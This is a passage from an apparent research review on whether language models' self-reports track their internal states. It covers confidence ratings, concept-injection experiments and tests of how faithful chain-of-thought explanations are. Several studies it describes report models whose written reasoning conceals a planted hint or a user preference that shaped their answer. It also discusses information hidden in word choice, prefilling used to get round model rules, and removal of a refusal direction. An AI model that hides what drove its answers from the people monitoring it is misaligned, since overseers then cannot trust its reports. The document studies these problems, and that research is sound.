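Kumaran and colleagues traced the information by blocking attention between chosen positions. If the model computed its confidence just in time, when asked for it, the final colon would need to draw on the question and the answer. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to the irrelevant token after the line break.

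In a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. The order of the layers suggests that the line break collects information from the answer first and the colon retrieves it later.

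In the longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the colon to the line break made no difference. More than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between them, and these may pass the stored signal along. The model might also evaluate the answer at those tokens, a form of just-in-time computation that the test at the colon could not detect. In another experiment, 50% of ratings changed when no later token had access to the last token of the answer, but only 20% changed when the line break alone kept its access. Much of the information therefore passes through the line break, though probably not all of it. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the dominant route, but not the only one.

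The line break had a similar role in Qwen 2.5 7B, in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. But adding noise to the line break did not disrupt Magistral's ratings, apparently because its written reasoning contained the same information.

### More than the probability of the words

The researchers summarised the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, such as their average and minimum, and used all six to predict Gemma's stated confidence. Together they explained 10% of its variance. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%, so Gemma's rating is evidently more than a readout of those probabilities. The state at the position just before the answer directly produces the answer's first token, but steering, patching and noising it left the rating unchanged.

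Although the stated confidence is a richer signal than the average token probability, it predicted correctness slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Some of the extra content may concern what the model will do next. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide in a separate step whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Across four models and two sets of questions, the class-based ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. Token probabilities usually predicted both about equally well. The part of the ratings not shared with token probabilities still predicted the decision but hardly predicted correctness. In Gemma, the hidden state after the answer also reflected the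 later decision more than whether the answer was correct.

A model that simply withheld answers when its confidence fell below some threshold would show part of this pattern, because any error in its confidence would carry over into its decision whether to answer. Either way, a stated "90%" partly measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer, so a user who reads it as the chance of being right partly misreads it.

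### A circuit that inflates the number

Stated confidence can also become inaccurate as the network produces its output. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, searched for the components that make two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, state high confidence in wrong answers. The models answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.49 and 0.57.

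For each wrong answer, the researchers substituted the correct one and kept the rest of the text the same. They then measured how strongly the network favoured high numbers over low ones, using the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities. They searched for the circuit in cases where the correct answer sharply reduced this preference, meaning that the model had assigned more confidence to its own wrong answer than to the correct one. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference.

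The 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, reproduced at least about 70% of the effect alone. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the components that mattered individually were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

Zhao and colleagues then subtracted an "overconfidence" direction from the ten most important components while the model gave its rating. They compared this steering with standard methods that leave the network unchanged. One of these, Platt scaling, fits a curve to answers already marked right or wrong and uses it to adjust the model's ratings.

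| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE with best steering | ECE with Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Steering greatly improved calibration, but Platt scaling did better in all four cases, even though the steering column uses whichever strength worked best on the same questions. The steering result is mainly useful as evidence that these components cause much of the overconfidence. A lower ECE also did not always mean better ratings overall. Increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 for Llama on PopQA lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since calibration had improved, the ratings must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

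In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's answers with other wrong answers instead of correct ones. For example, when Qwen gave a man's occupation as "architect" and the right answer was "politician", they substituted "priest". Wrong substitutes reduced the preference for high numbers by 7.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for correct ones, and the same ten components ranked highest. They conclude that the circuit expresses confidence in whatever the model has said, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

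But they had selected cases where the truth lowered confidence. In cases where the truth raised it, none of the ten most important components were in the first circuit's top ten. So these models may have one process that favours their own answers and another that responds to correctness. This could fit with the stored evaluation in Gemma if a later stage raises that evaluation as the model puts it into words, but the two studies examined different models.

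### What the hidden states contain and the words leave out

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the stated confidence of two models that reason in writing with a probe's estimates from their hidden states. They trained the probe on 10,000 trivia questions to read the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer. On EntityQuestions, which the probe had not seen in training, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.529, compared with 0.014 for the probe's estimate.

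That comparison favours the probe, because the researchers had fitted it to answers marked right or wrong but had not fitted the model's stated confidence in the same way. AUROC is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on calibration, and the probe still scored higher, at 0.91 against 0.81. Probes also did better in all three subject areas tested in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), and in the event-forecasting model studied in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). That model was right only 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 93%.

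Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that in Qwen2.5-7B the direction in the hidden states that best predicted accuracy was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted stated confidence. This alone is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because probes with nearly perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings. Their intervention is more persuasive evidence. They read an accuracy estimate from the hidden states and steered the stated confidence towards it, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

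Much of what probes detect may be the difficulty of the question. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to about 0.65, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found that probes on early layers predicted whether a model's repeated answers to factual questions would agree, but a classifier given only the words of the question did as well or better in nine of 11 cases. However, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in the reasoning added little across questions once difficulty was known, but could still separate two answers to the same question.

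A probe may also detect an error without predicting its consequences. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting which ones would lead to a wrong final answer. A system that interrupted the model whenever the probe detected an error would therefore stop many attempts that were going to recover. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two extreme values, and the error rate was nearly the same at both.

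### Does the model monitor itself?

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) argue in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that language models are second-order systems, meaning they judge an answer using a signal partly separate from the one used to choose it. They showed Gemma its own trivia answers, asked whether each was right, and then let it answer again.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities predicted which wrong answers it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while its earlier stated confidence scored 0.74 and a probe at the line break scored 0.89. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of those it accepted, which helped raise its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. Among the wrong answers it changed, a probe at the line break also weakly predicted which new answers would be right (AUROC 0.61),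 while a combination of the model's outward signals did no better than chance.

When the researchers hid the answer from the network, restoring the line break's hidden state recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to detect errors. Erasing that state alone had no effect. At some layers, erasing it along with the answer's last token reduced error detection more than erasing the token alone, so the two positions probably hold overlapping copies of the signal.

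This suggests second-order monitoring, because the signal can disagree with the process that produced the answer. But there are simpler explanations. The rule that a first-order system can't detect its own errors holds for a choice between two options. In open-ended trivia, the most probable answer might have a probability of only 20%, so a first-order system could detect from that probability that the answer is likely wrong.

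Token probabilities did not predict Gemma's rejections. This is stronger evidence, but those probabilities cover only the answer Gemma gave, not how it ranked the alternatives. Rereading the finished answer may also have given Gemma the late evidence that lets a first-order system catch a mistake.

The signal could also be a judgement about the task, that this answer fits this question, rather than about the model. Gemma can make that judgement about anyone's answer, and it separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply when the researchers supplied the wrong answers, even plausible ones, than when it judged its own. The absence of any effect just before the answer shows that the rating isn't a copy of the signal that produced the answer's first token, but it also suggests that the evaluation doesn't examine that signal. Evidence of a second-order representation would be stronger if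 the state at the line break changed when researchers tampered with how Gemma reached an answer while leaving the question and answer the same.

Self-monitoring can work even if this question is unsettled, since Gemma's evaluation already predicts which answers it will reject and revise. However, a model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues had five small Qwen models rate the same answers with a number from 0 to 100 and with one of five labels, and the two ratings correlated at only 0.13. The models rated 87% of answers 90 or higher, but they passed on 27% of those same questions when they were allowed to pass and penalized for wrong answers.

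## Reporting states that experimenters plant or change

A model can rate its own answer accurately just by judging the text. In concept injection, researchers plant a state in the network, leave the text unchanged and ask the model whether it notices anything. The text therefore doesn't help the model answer, and the researchers can check its report against the state they planted.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a concept such as "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the hidden state just before its reply. He then subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with other words, which leaves roughly what is special to bread. During the test, he added the vector v to the hidden state h at one layer:

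h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection.

The model first reads a message from a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on half of the trials. It answers "Ok." The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a hit, a reply had to make sense, claim to notice a thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before using the word for that concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model first talks about amphitheatres, for example, and then infers from its own words that the thought was planted. A false alarm was a claim to notice a thought when none had been injected.

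Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored hits on about 20% of trials when the injection came about two thirds of the way through the network, and the released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. The 20% figure is somewhat inflated because Lindsey chose the layer and strength based on their results, but chance would produce almost no hits.

Most trials failed. Weak injections usually went unnoticed. With strong ones, the injected concept dominated the reply, as when the vector for "dust" led the model to describe a faint speck of dust. With "ocean", the model wrote: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In successful replies, a model may add that the thought feels too intense or seems to come from outside, but experimenters can confirm only that there was a thought and what it was about.

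The explanation at the start also matters. When Opus 4.1 was asked just whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised its share of "yes" replies from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

### Does injection just make the model say yes?

The model's default answer is "no", so anything that makes "no" less likely could produce hits without the model detecting the injection. An injection might push the model towards "yes" in general, or it might make the model less certain of every word. In the second case, the output probabilities spread out (their entropy rises), the gap between "no" and "yes" narrows, and the model sometimes answers "yes". The planted word is then likely to follow because the vector is still active.

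Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no". At the strength used in the main experiment, the injections did not make it answer "yes" more often. Other models may differ. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Victor Godet found a similar push towards "yes" in Mistral-22B whether the question was about introspection or about whether 1 + 1 = 3.

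Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used harder control questions that still mentioned injection. They asked Qwen3-235B whether *another* model had received a planted thought. At many layers, injection made Qwen answer "yes" to this question as often as to the one about itself. Even at a layer where the two rates differed, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still answered "yes" more often about its own planted thoughts than to any of these questions. So a bias brought out by the wording explains some of Qwen's hits, but not all of them. Lindsey's control questions, which were unrelated to injection, would not reveal such a bias in Claude.

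A task with more than two answers avoids the problem. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a prompt containing ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or nowhere, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Qwen3-4B identified the right position on 54% of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B on 44% and Gemma-3-12B on 66%. Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. A bias towards "yes" or general uncertainty would not favour the right position over the other nine, so the models must have used information about where the change was.

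These figures are probably too high for an average concept, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials. The models also sometimes failed to recognise that nothing had been injected. Llama named a position on 87% of those trials when the labels were the digits 0 to 9 in random order.

### Noticing something without knowing what

In the original experiment, a model has to notice the planted thought and also name it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that these are separate abilities, and that open models use something like introspection only for the first. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. Among its coherent replies, Qwen reported a planted thought in up to 54%, depending on the layer, but named the right one in no more than 14%.

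Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had partial access to the planted concept, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Instead, the guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the concept was. Qwen also answers "apple" with 97% probability when simply told to name a word.

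The model could name the right concept without introspection, because the injection pushes it to talk about that concept anyway. To check this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen reported planted thoughts about as often as before, but with injections in the second half of the network it mentioned the right concept much less often. The timing of the guesses also fits this explanation. Right guesses came about 15 to 43 words into a reply, depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong ones, as if the injection took time to override the model's default guess. Lederman and Mahowald liken the pattern to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may sense that something is off and then make up what it was.

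Claude shows hints of the same split between detecting a change and naming it. When Lindsey injected the negatives of concept vectors, Opus 4.1 detected them about as well as ordinary ones, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no visible pattern. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the negative of the "bread" vector should represent. Still, it suggests that the 20% figure, which counts only trials where Opus named the right concept, understates how often Opus detects a change.

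The split also makes one obvious test of the entropy explanation inconclusive. If the experimenter plants "bread" and asks whether the model detects a thought about volcanoes, a model that is merely uncertain should answer "yes" as often as when the question names bread. But so should a model that has detected a change and can't tell what it is.

### What holds the answer back

Base models, which have had only pretraining, are no good at this task. Gemma 3 27B's base version claimed to notice a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% without. To find out where the ability comes from, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of its training. Here they counted any claim to notice a thought as a hit, whether or not the model named it. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies, its hit rate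 was still 11.5 percentage points below its false-alarm rate. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model is trained to favour the better of two replies, its hit rate was 9.8 points above its false-alarm rate, and it gave almost no false alarms.

The effect seems to depend on the contrast between good and bad replies. Training on the good replies alone did not help, and neither did DPO with shuffled preferences. The subject of the replies made little difference, so the training data did not need to include examples of introspection. No one knows why learning to prefer one reply to another has this effect.

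Macar and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in the finished version of Gemma. They split the computation at each layer into many small components called features. Some features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no". The most important gate is normally highly active but becomes inactive when researchers inject a strong vector. Hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called "evidence carriers", each respond to changes in particular directions and suppress the gates. When enough of them are active, the gates stop pushing the model towards "no" and it can answer "yes".

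Returning the top gates to their normal activity during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when the researchers wrote the "yes" for the model and had it complete the sentence with a concept, the same intervention lowered its success only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model could therefore lose most of its ability to report an injection while keeping most of its ability to name the injected concept.

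In 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the vector pointing from the first concept to the second and its reverse. This could not happen if detection depended on a single direction in the hidden states, so it also counts against the idea that the vectors simply push the model towards answering "yes".

Post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, which may suppress accurate reports. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that makes it refuse requests. Their results are below, with Lederman and Mahowald's results at the best layer of Llama 3.1 405B for comparison.

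| Model | False alarms | Reports a planted thought | Reports it and names it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 7.3% | 63.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% | 31.7% | 12.9% |

The change may only have made Gemma readier to say "yes". Suppose that the model has an internal alarm signal, that its values follow a normal curve, that an injection shifts the curve upwards, and that the model says "yes" when the signal passes a threshold. Signal detection theory measures the shift in standard deviations as

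d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With the refusal direction removed, d′ is z(0.638) − z(0.073), or about 1.8. If the unchanged model had the same d′, its hit rate of 10.8% should come with false alarms on about 0.1% of trials, which is hard to tell from the 0% that Macar and colleagues observed. So a lower threshold is enough to explain the gain, and there is no need to suppose that Gemma became better at detecting anything. In all three rows, about four in ten of the reports name the right concept, which again suggests that removing the refusal direction affected whether Gemma spoke up much more than what it knew.

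A trained vector improved naming more. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector, added unchanged on every trial, on correct answers for 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 points and detection with the right name by 55, without adding false alarms. It helped even when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, which they take as a sign that the vector mostly brings out an ability the model already has.

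Zou and colleagues found a similar split in function among attention heads, the individual units that perform attention, in their ten-position task. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affects whether the model names a position at all, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which one. To separate the two effects, they recorded two runs in which they had injected the concept at different words. They then copied what the gate heads produced in the first run, and what the router heads produced in the second, into a run with no injection. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still carried the location.

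Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B. But the tasks differ, because pointing to a word requires moving information between tokens, and answering only "yes" may not. Both studies find a stage that determines whether the model reports a change, and this stage is partly separate from the information about what the change was or where it occurred.

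Some planted concepts are easier to report than others mainly because the gate heads are more responsive to the changes they cause, not because those changes are larger. A network can contain a large change that has little effect on these heads. For the concepts that models located well, the main change in the heads' input was 8% to 22% larger than for those they located badly, but the heads were 20% to 80% more responsive to it.

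### Signals missing from the answer

If gates can block a report, a model's "no" is poor evidence that it has registered nothing. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* how much a model can register while still answering "no". They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first turn of a conversation, and stopped the injection before asking about them. The model could therefore detect a planted concept only through traces left in its stored hidden states.

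When asked directly, the model seemed not to detect the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. But the researchers also read the hidden states at earlier layers as if they were the final output, a technique called the logit lens. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, was strongest around layer 60, and then dropped sharply in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same rise and fall in two much larger models.

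The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but to only 0.8% without one. Some of this difference could still be uncertainty. Injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points.

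The model's accuracy could improve without better information about the mechanism. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it scored 68% with no document and 84% with a page of meaningless filler, where chance is 50%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the informative document had the opposite effect and reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. The reliability of a model's denial therefore depends partly on the preamble, and a preamble that makes one model more accurate can make another less accurate.

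The hidden states also contained information about which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. Under the best prompt, the model's choice from a numbered list carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept. It picked "programming" almost every time that was the right answer and never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply to this apparent evidence against their view that a concept can remain in the network and influence a choice without the model recognising it as planted. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. In fact, under the prompt that gave the most information about the concept, the model was at chance in saying whether there had been an injection.

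A rating on a scale might reveal weak signals that a yes-or-no answer hides. Martorell's study of numeric self-ratings found that models' ratings of states such as wellbeing and focus follow internal directions for those states, and shift with them. The ratings are therefore grounded, but the model may not recognise the state before rating it, because a change along the "focus" direction might favour a higher number directly. A 7 from one model also may not mean the same as a 7 from another.

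### When the prompt plants the idea

A stronger objection to the whole method is that a model may be detecting that its state is odd, whatever the cause, rather than that someone has tampered with it. In Lindsey's experiment, the state was odd on exactly the trials where he had tampered with it, so the results can't distinguish these two possibilities. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the hidden states alone and used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X."

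In the first test, the models chose between an injected thought and no intervention. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey had found in Claude, with many hits and very few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often classed the gaslight trials as injections. This alone is not very damaging, because the prompt had introduced an idea and the only other choice was to say that nothing had happened.

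The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma 3 27B, which had done fairly well with two options, also failed with three. The third option should have helped a model that could specifically detect tampering.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly *is* introspective access, provided that the report depends on the anomaly and isn't a direct translation of it into words. They also have some evidence that their models treat text and injections differently. When they wrote the concept word at one of the ten positions instead of injecting it, the models rarely pointed to it. But one odd word in a list is a much weaker influence than an instruction to be obsessed with something, so this result does not answer the objection for prompts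 like those of Singh and colleagues.

The objection may not matter much for self-monitoring, because an agent that slows down whenever its state is abnormal would benefit whether the cause was tampering or a strange prompt. It matters more to a listener who wants to know whether somebody has altered the network, since "I detect an injected thought" could just mean that the user wrote something peculiar.

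Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude, since nobody outside Anthropic can change its hidden states. They found that other models can match Opus 4.1's pattern of hits and false alarms without being able to tell an injection from a prompt, so that pattern is not enough to credit Claude with the ability. Their results do not show that Opus 4.1 would fail the test.

### Planted thoughts, text and intentions

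Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to the missing test. He injected a concept while Claude was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. All the models he tried could do both far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the planted concept had not simply overwritten the text. But he never asked the models whether an idea had come from the text or from tampering, the question the open models failed. He also considers the result unsurprising, since different attention heads could fetch the two kinds of information.

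He also tested whether models can change their own states on request. Every model represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them while copying out an unrelated sentence than when told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about them worked about as well as an instruction. Most models still represented aquariums more than usual when told not to think about them. In Opus 4.1, the extra activity had faded by the final layer, so the model could represent aquariums without writing about them. These results may not require introspection, because the network can attend to the mention of aquariums in the prompt, and the instruction may only make it attend more.

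The remaining experiment most resembles everyday self-monitoring, because the model has a practical reason to check itself. People can write part of Claude's reply for it, which is called prefilling and is often used to get round its rules. Lindsey prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer to a question, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states before the prefilled word, Opus 4.1 became much more likely to say it had meant the word, and often invented a reason.

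Injecting a different word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefill. So Claude was partly checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say, not just rereading the conversation and judging whether "bread" fitted. The injection worked best a little past the halfway point of the model's layers, earlier than the best layer for detecting planted thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism. A check like this could help a model disown words that a user has inserted into its response. But the check relies on the record, so a model whose record has been altered will treat the planted word as its own.

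## Explanations of decisions, tested by changing the input

Claude's invented reasons for a prefilled word show how readily a model explains a choice it did not make. In ordinary decisions, researchers haven't planted the cause, but they can still test an explanation by changing the input it cites. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from a patient's record and gives the patient's age as its main reason. An experimenter can change only the age and ask again. If the prediction stays the same at every age, the explanation was probably wrong. Nisbett and Wilson tested people's explanations in the same way, by varying the details in a job applicant's file.

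Researchers use this test to estimate an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the behaviour. They often do this by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well the explanation lets an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input, or "counterfactual".

An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers to changed inputs without correctly describing how the model produces them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 describes the wrong method, but anyone who believed it would predict the right sum for every other pair of numbers. Changing the input is therefore a better test of claims about which facts mattered than of claims about how the model processed them. The test can also miss a real cause. If age and chest pain are each enough for the diagnosis, changing the age alone will have no effect.

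### Planted hints

The best-known version of the test adds a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model then switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers usually look for that mention in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This text is partly a tool for solving the problem, but it is also a self-report when someone reads it to learn why the model answered as it did.

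*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts two studies, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and an Anthropic team in 2025, which found that models frequently base their answers on a hint that their reasoning never mentions. The 2025 study tested reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that these models disclosed the hint well under 20% of the time, though this is a loose figure because the study used six kinds of hint. Rewarding the models for correct answers made their reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

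*CRoS* (2026) sets out one way to calculate such a rate. The hints point to wrong answers, and the experimenters keep only the questions that the model gets right without a hint. Then

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a model switches its answer on 40 of 200 questions and its reasoning credits the hint in six of those, the rate is 15%. The other 160 questions do not count, so a model that credited the hint on every question would score 100%. A model that resists hints switches too rarely for the rate to be measured, so the test becomes less useful as models improve. The test also covers only a cause that the experimenter chose in advance, usually one that stands out in a short prompt.

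A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) counted reasoning as an admission only if it stated a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. They gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a preference, such as political leaning, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

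All 15 models were less likely to admit tailoring their answers when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, even though the words were identical. They were also less likely to admit it when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, and telling models that somebody would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. This is a problem for anyone overseeing agents, because agents get much of their information through tools.

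The absolute rates are harder to interpret. Pooled across models, answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, but with two sides to choose from, some would have matched anyway, which left the model no influence to report. Gema and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the evidence.

### Written reasoning in late 2026

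*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways written reasoning can mislead, each of which needs its own test. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which hint tests can expose. It may need the extra computation that writing provides, but write words that do not reflect that computation. To detect this, researchers alter the reasoning and check whether performance falls as it should. Finally, a model may hide information in its choice of words, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning should make the model perform worse.

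Davies and Bearman reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reports a set of tests covering all three. By Anthropic's scores, unfaithful reasoning persists but is becoming less common in more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically. Since the companies use different tests, nobody can say whose models give the most faithful reasoning.

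The clearest recent change is a decline in informativeness from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model reads Astra's reasoning and tries to work out facts about Astra's behaviour, including whether a planted change influenced its answer. Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared longer passages.

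On two of the tests it did not disappear. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. On the one that used health questions and a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so the model became less open in its reasoning but more open in its reply. Neither a single faithfulness score nor a test of the reasoning alone would show this.

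Readers learn less from shorter reasoning, even if it contains no more falsehoods. Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. As models learn to do more without written reasoning, fewer of their decisions will meet that condition. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could.

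### How much an explanation tells a reader

Hint tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much useful information explanations contain. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer and guesses how the first model will answer a similar question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then compare the two accuracies, in a measure they call Normalized Simulatability Gain:

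NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor is right about 80 of 100 similar questions without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 30%. If accuracy had risen from 60 to 66 instead, the gain would be 6 points out of a possible 40, and the NSG would be 15%. The 6 points are a net gain, so the explanations might have corrected ten guesses and spoiled four.

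The questions came from seven public datasets. Six required a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had diabetes or an employee would soon resign, and the seventh consisted of moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups. The researchers paired each question with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so that the changed case was realistic. This gave 7,000 pairs. They tested 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families and averaged the results over five predictors.

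Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%). The average NSG varied widely by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Larger models gave better explanations within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

Some explanations misled the predictors. Across the ten models with published figures, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, and the rates were highest for the smallest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

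A model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question would produce some of these errors however good its explanations were. The researchers sampled two models repeatedly to measure this effect. A predictor that knew each model's most likely answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' measured NSG was about 35%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the shortfall from 100%.

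Mayne and colleagues next asked whether a model explains itself better than another model would. They replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family.

| Family of the model to predict | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
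| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

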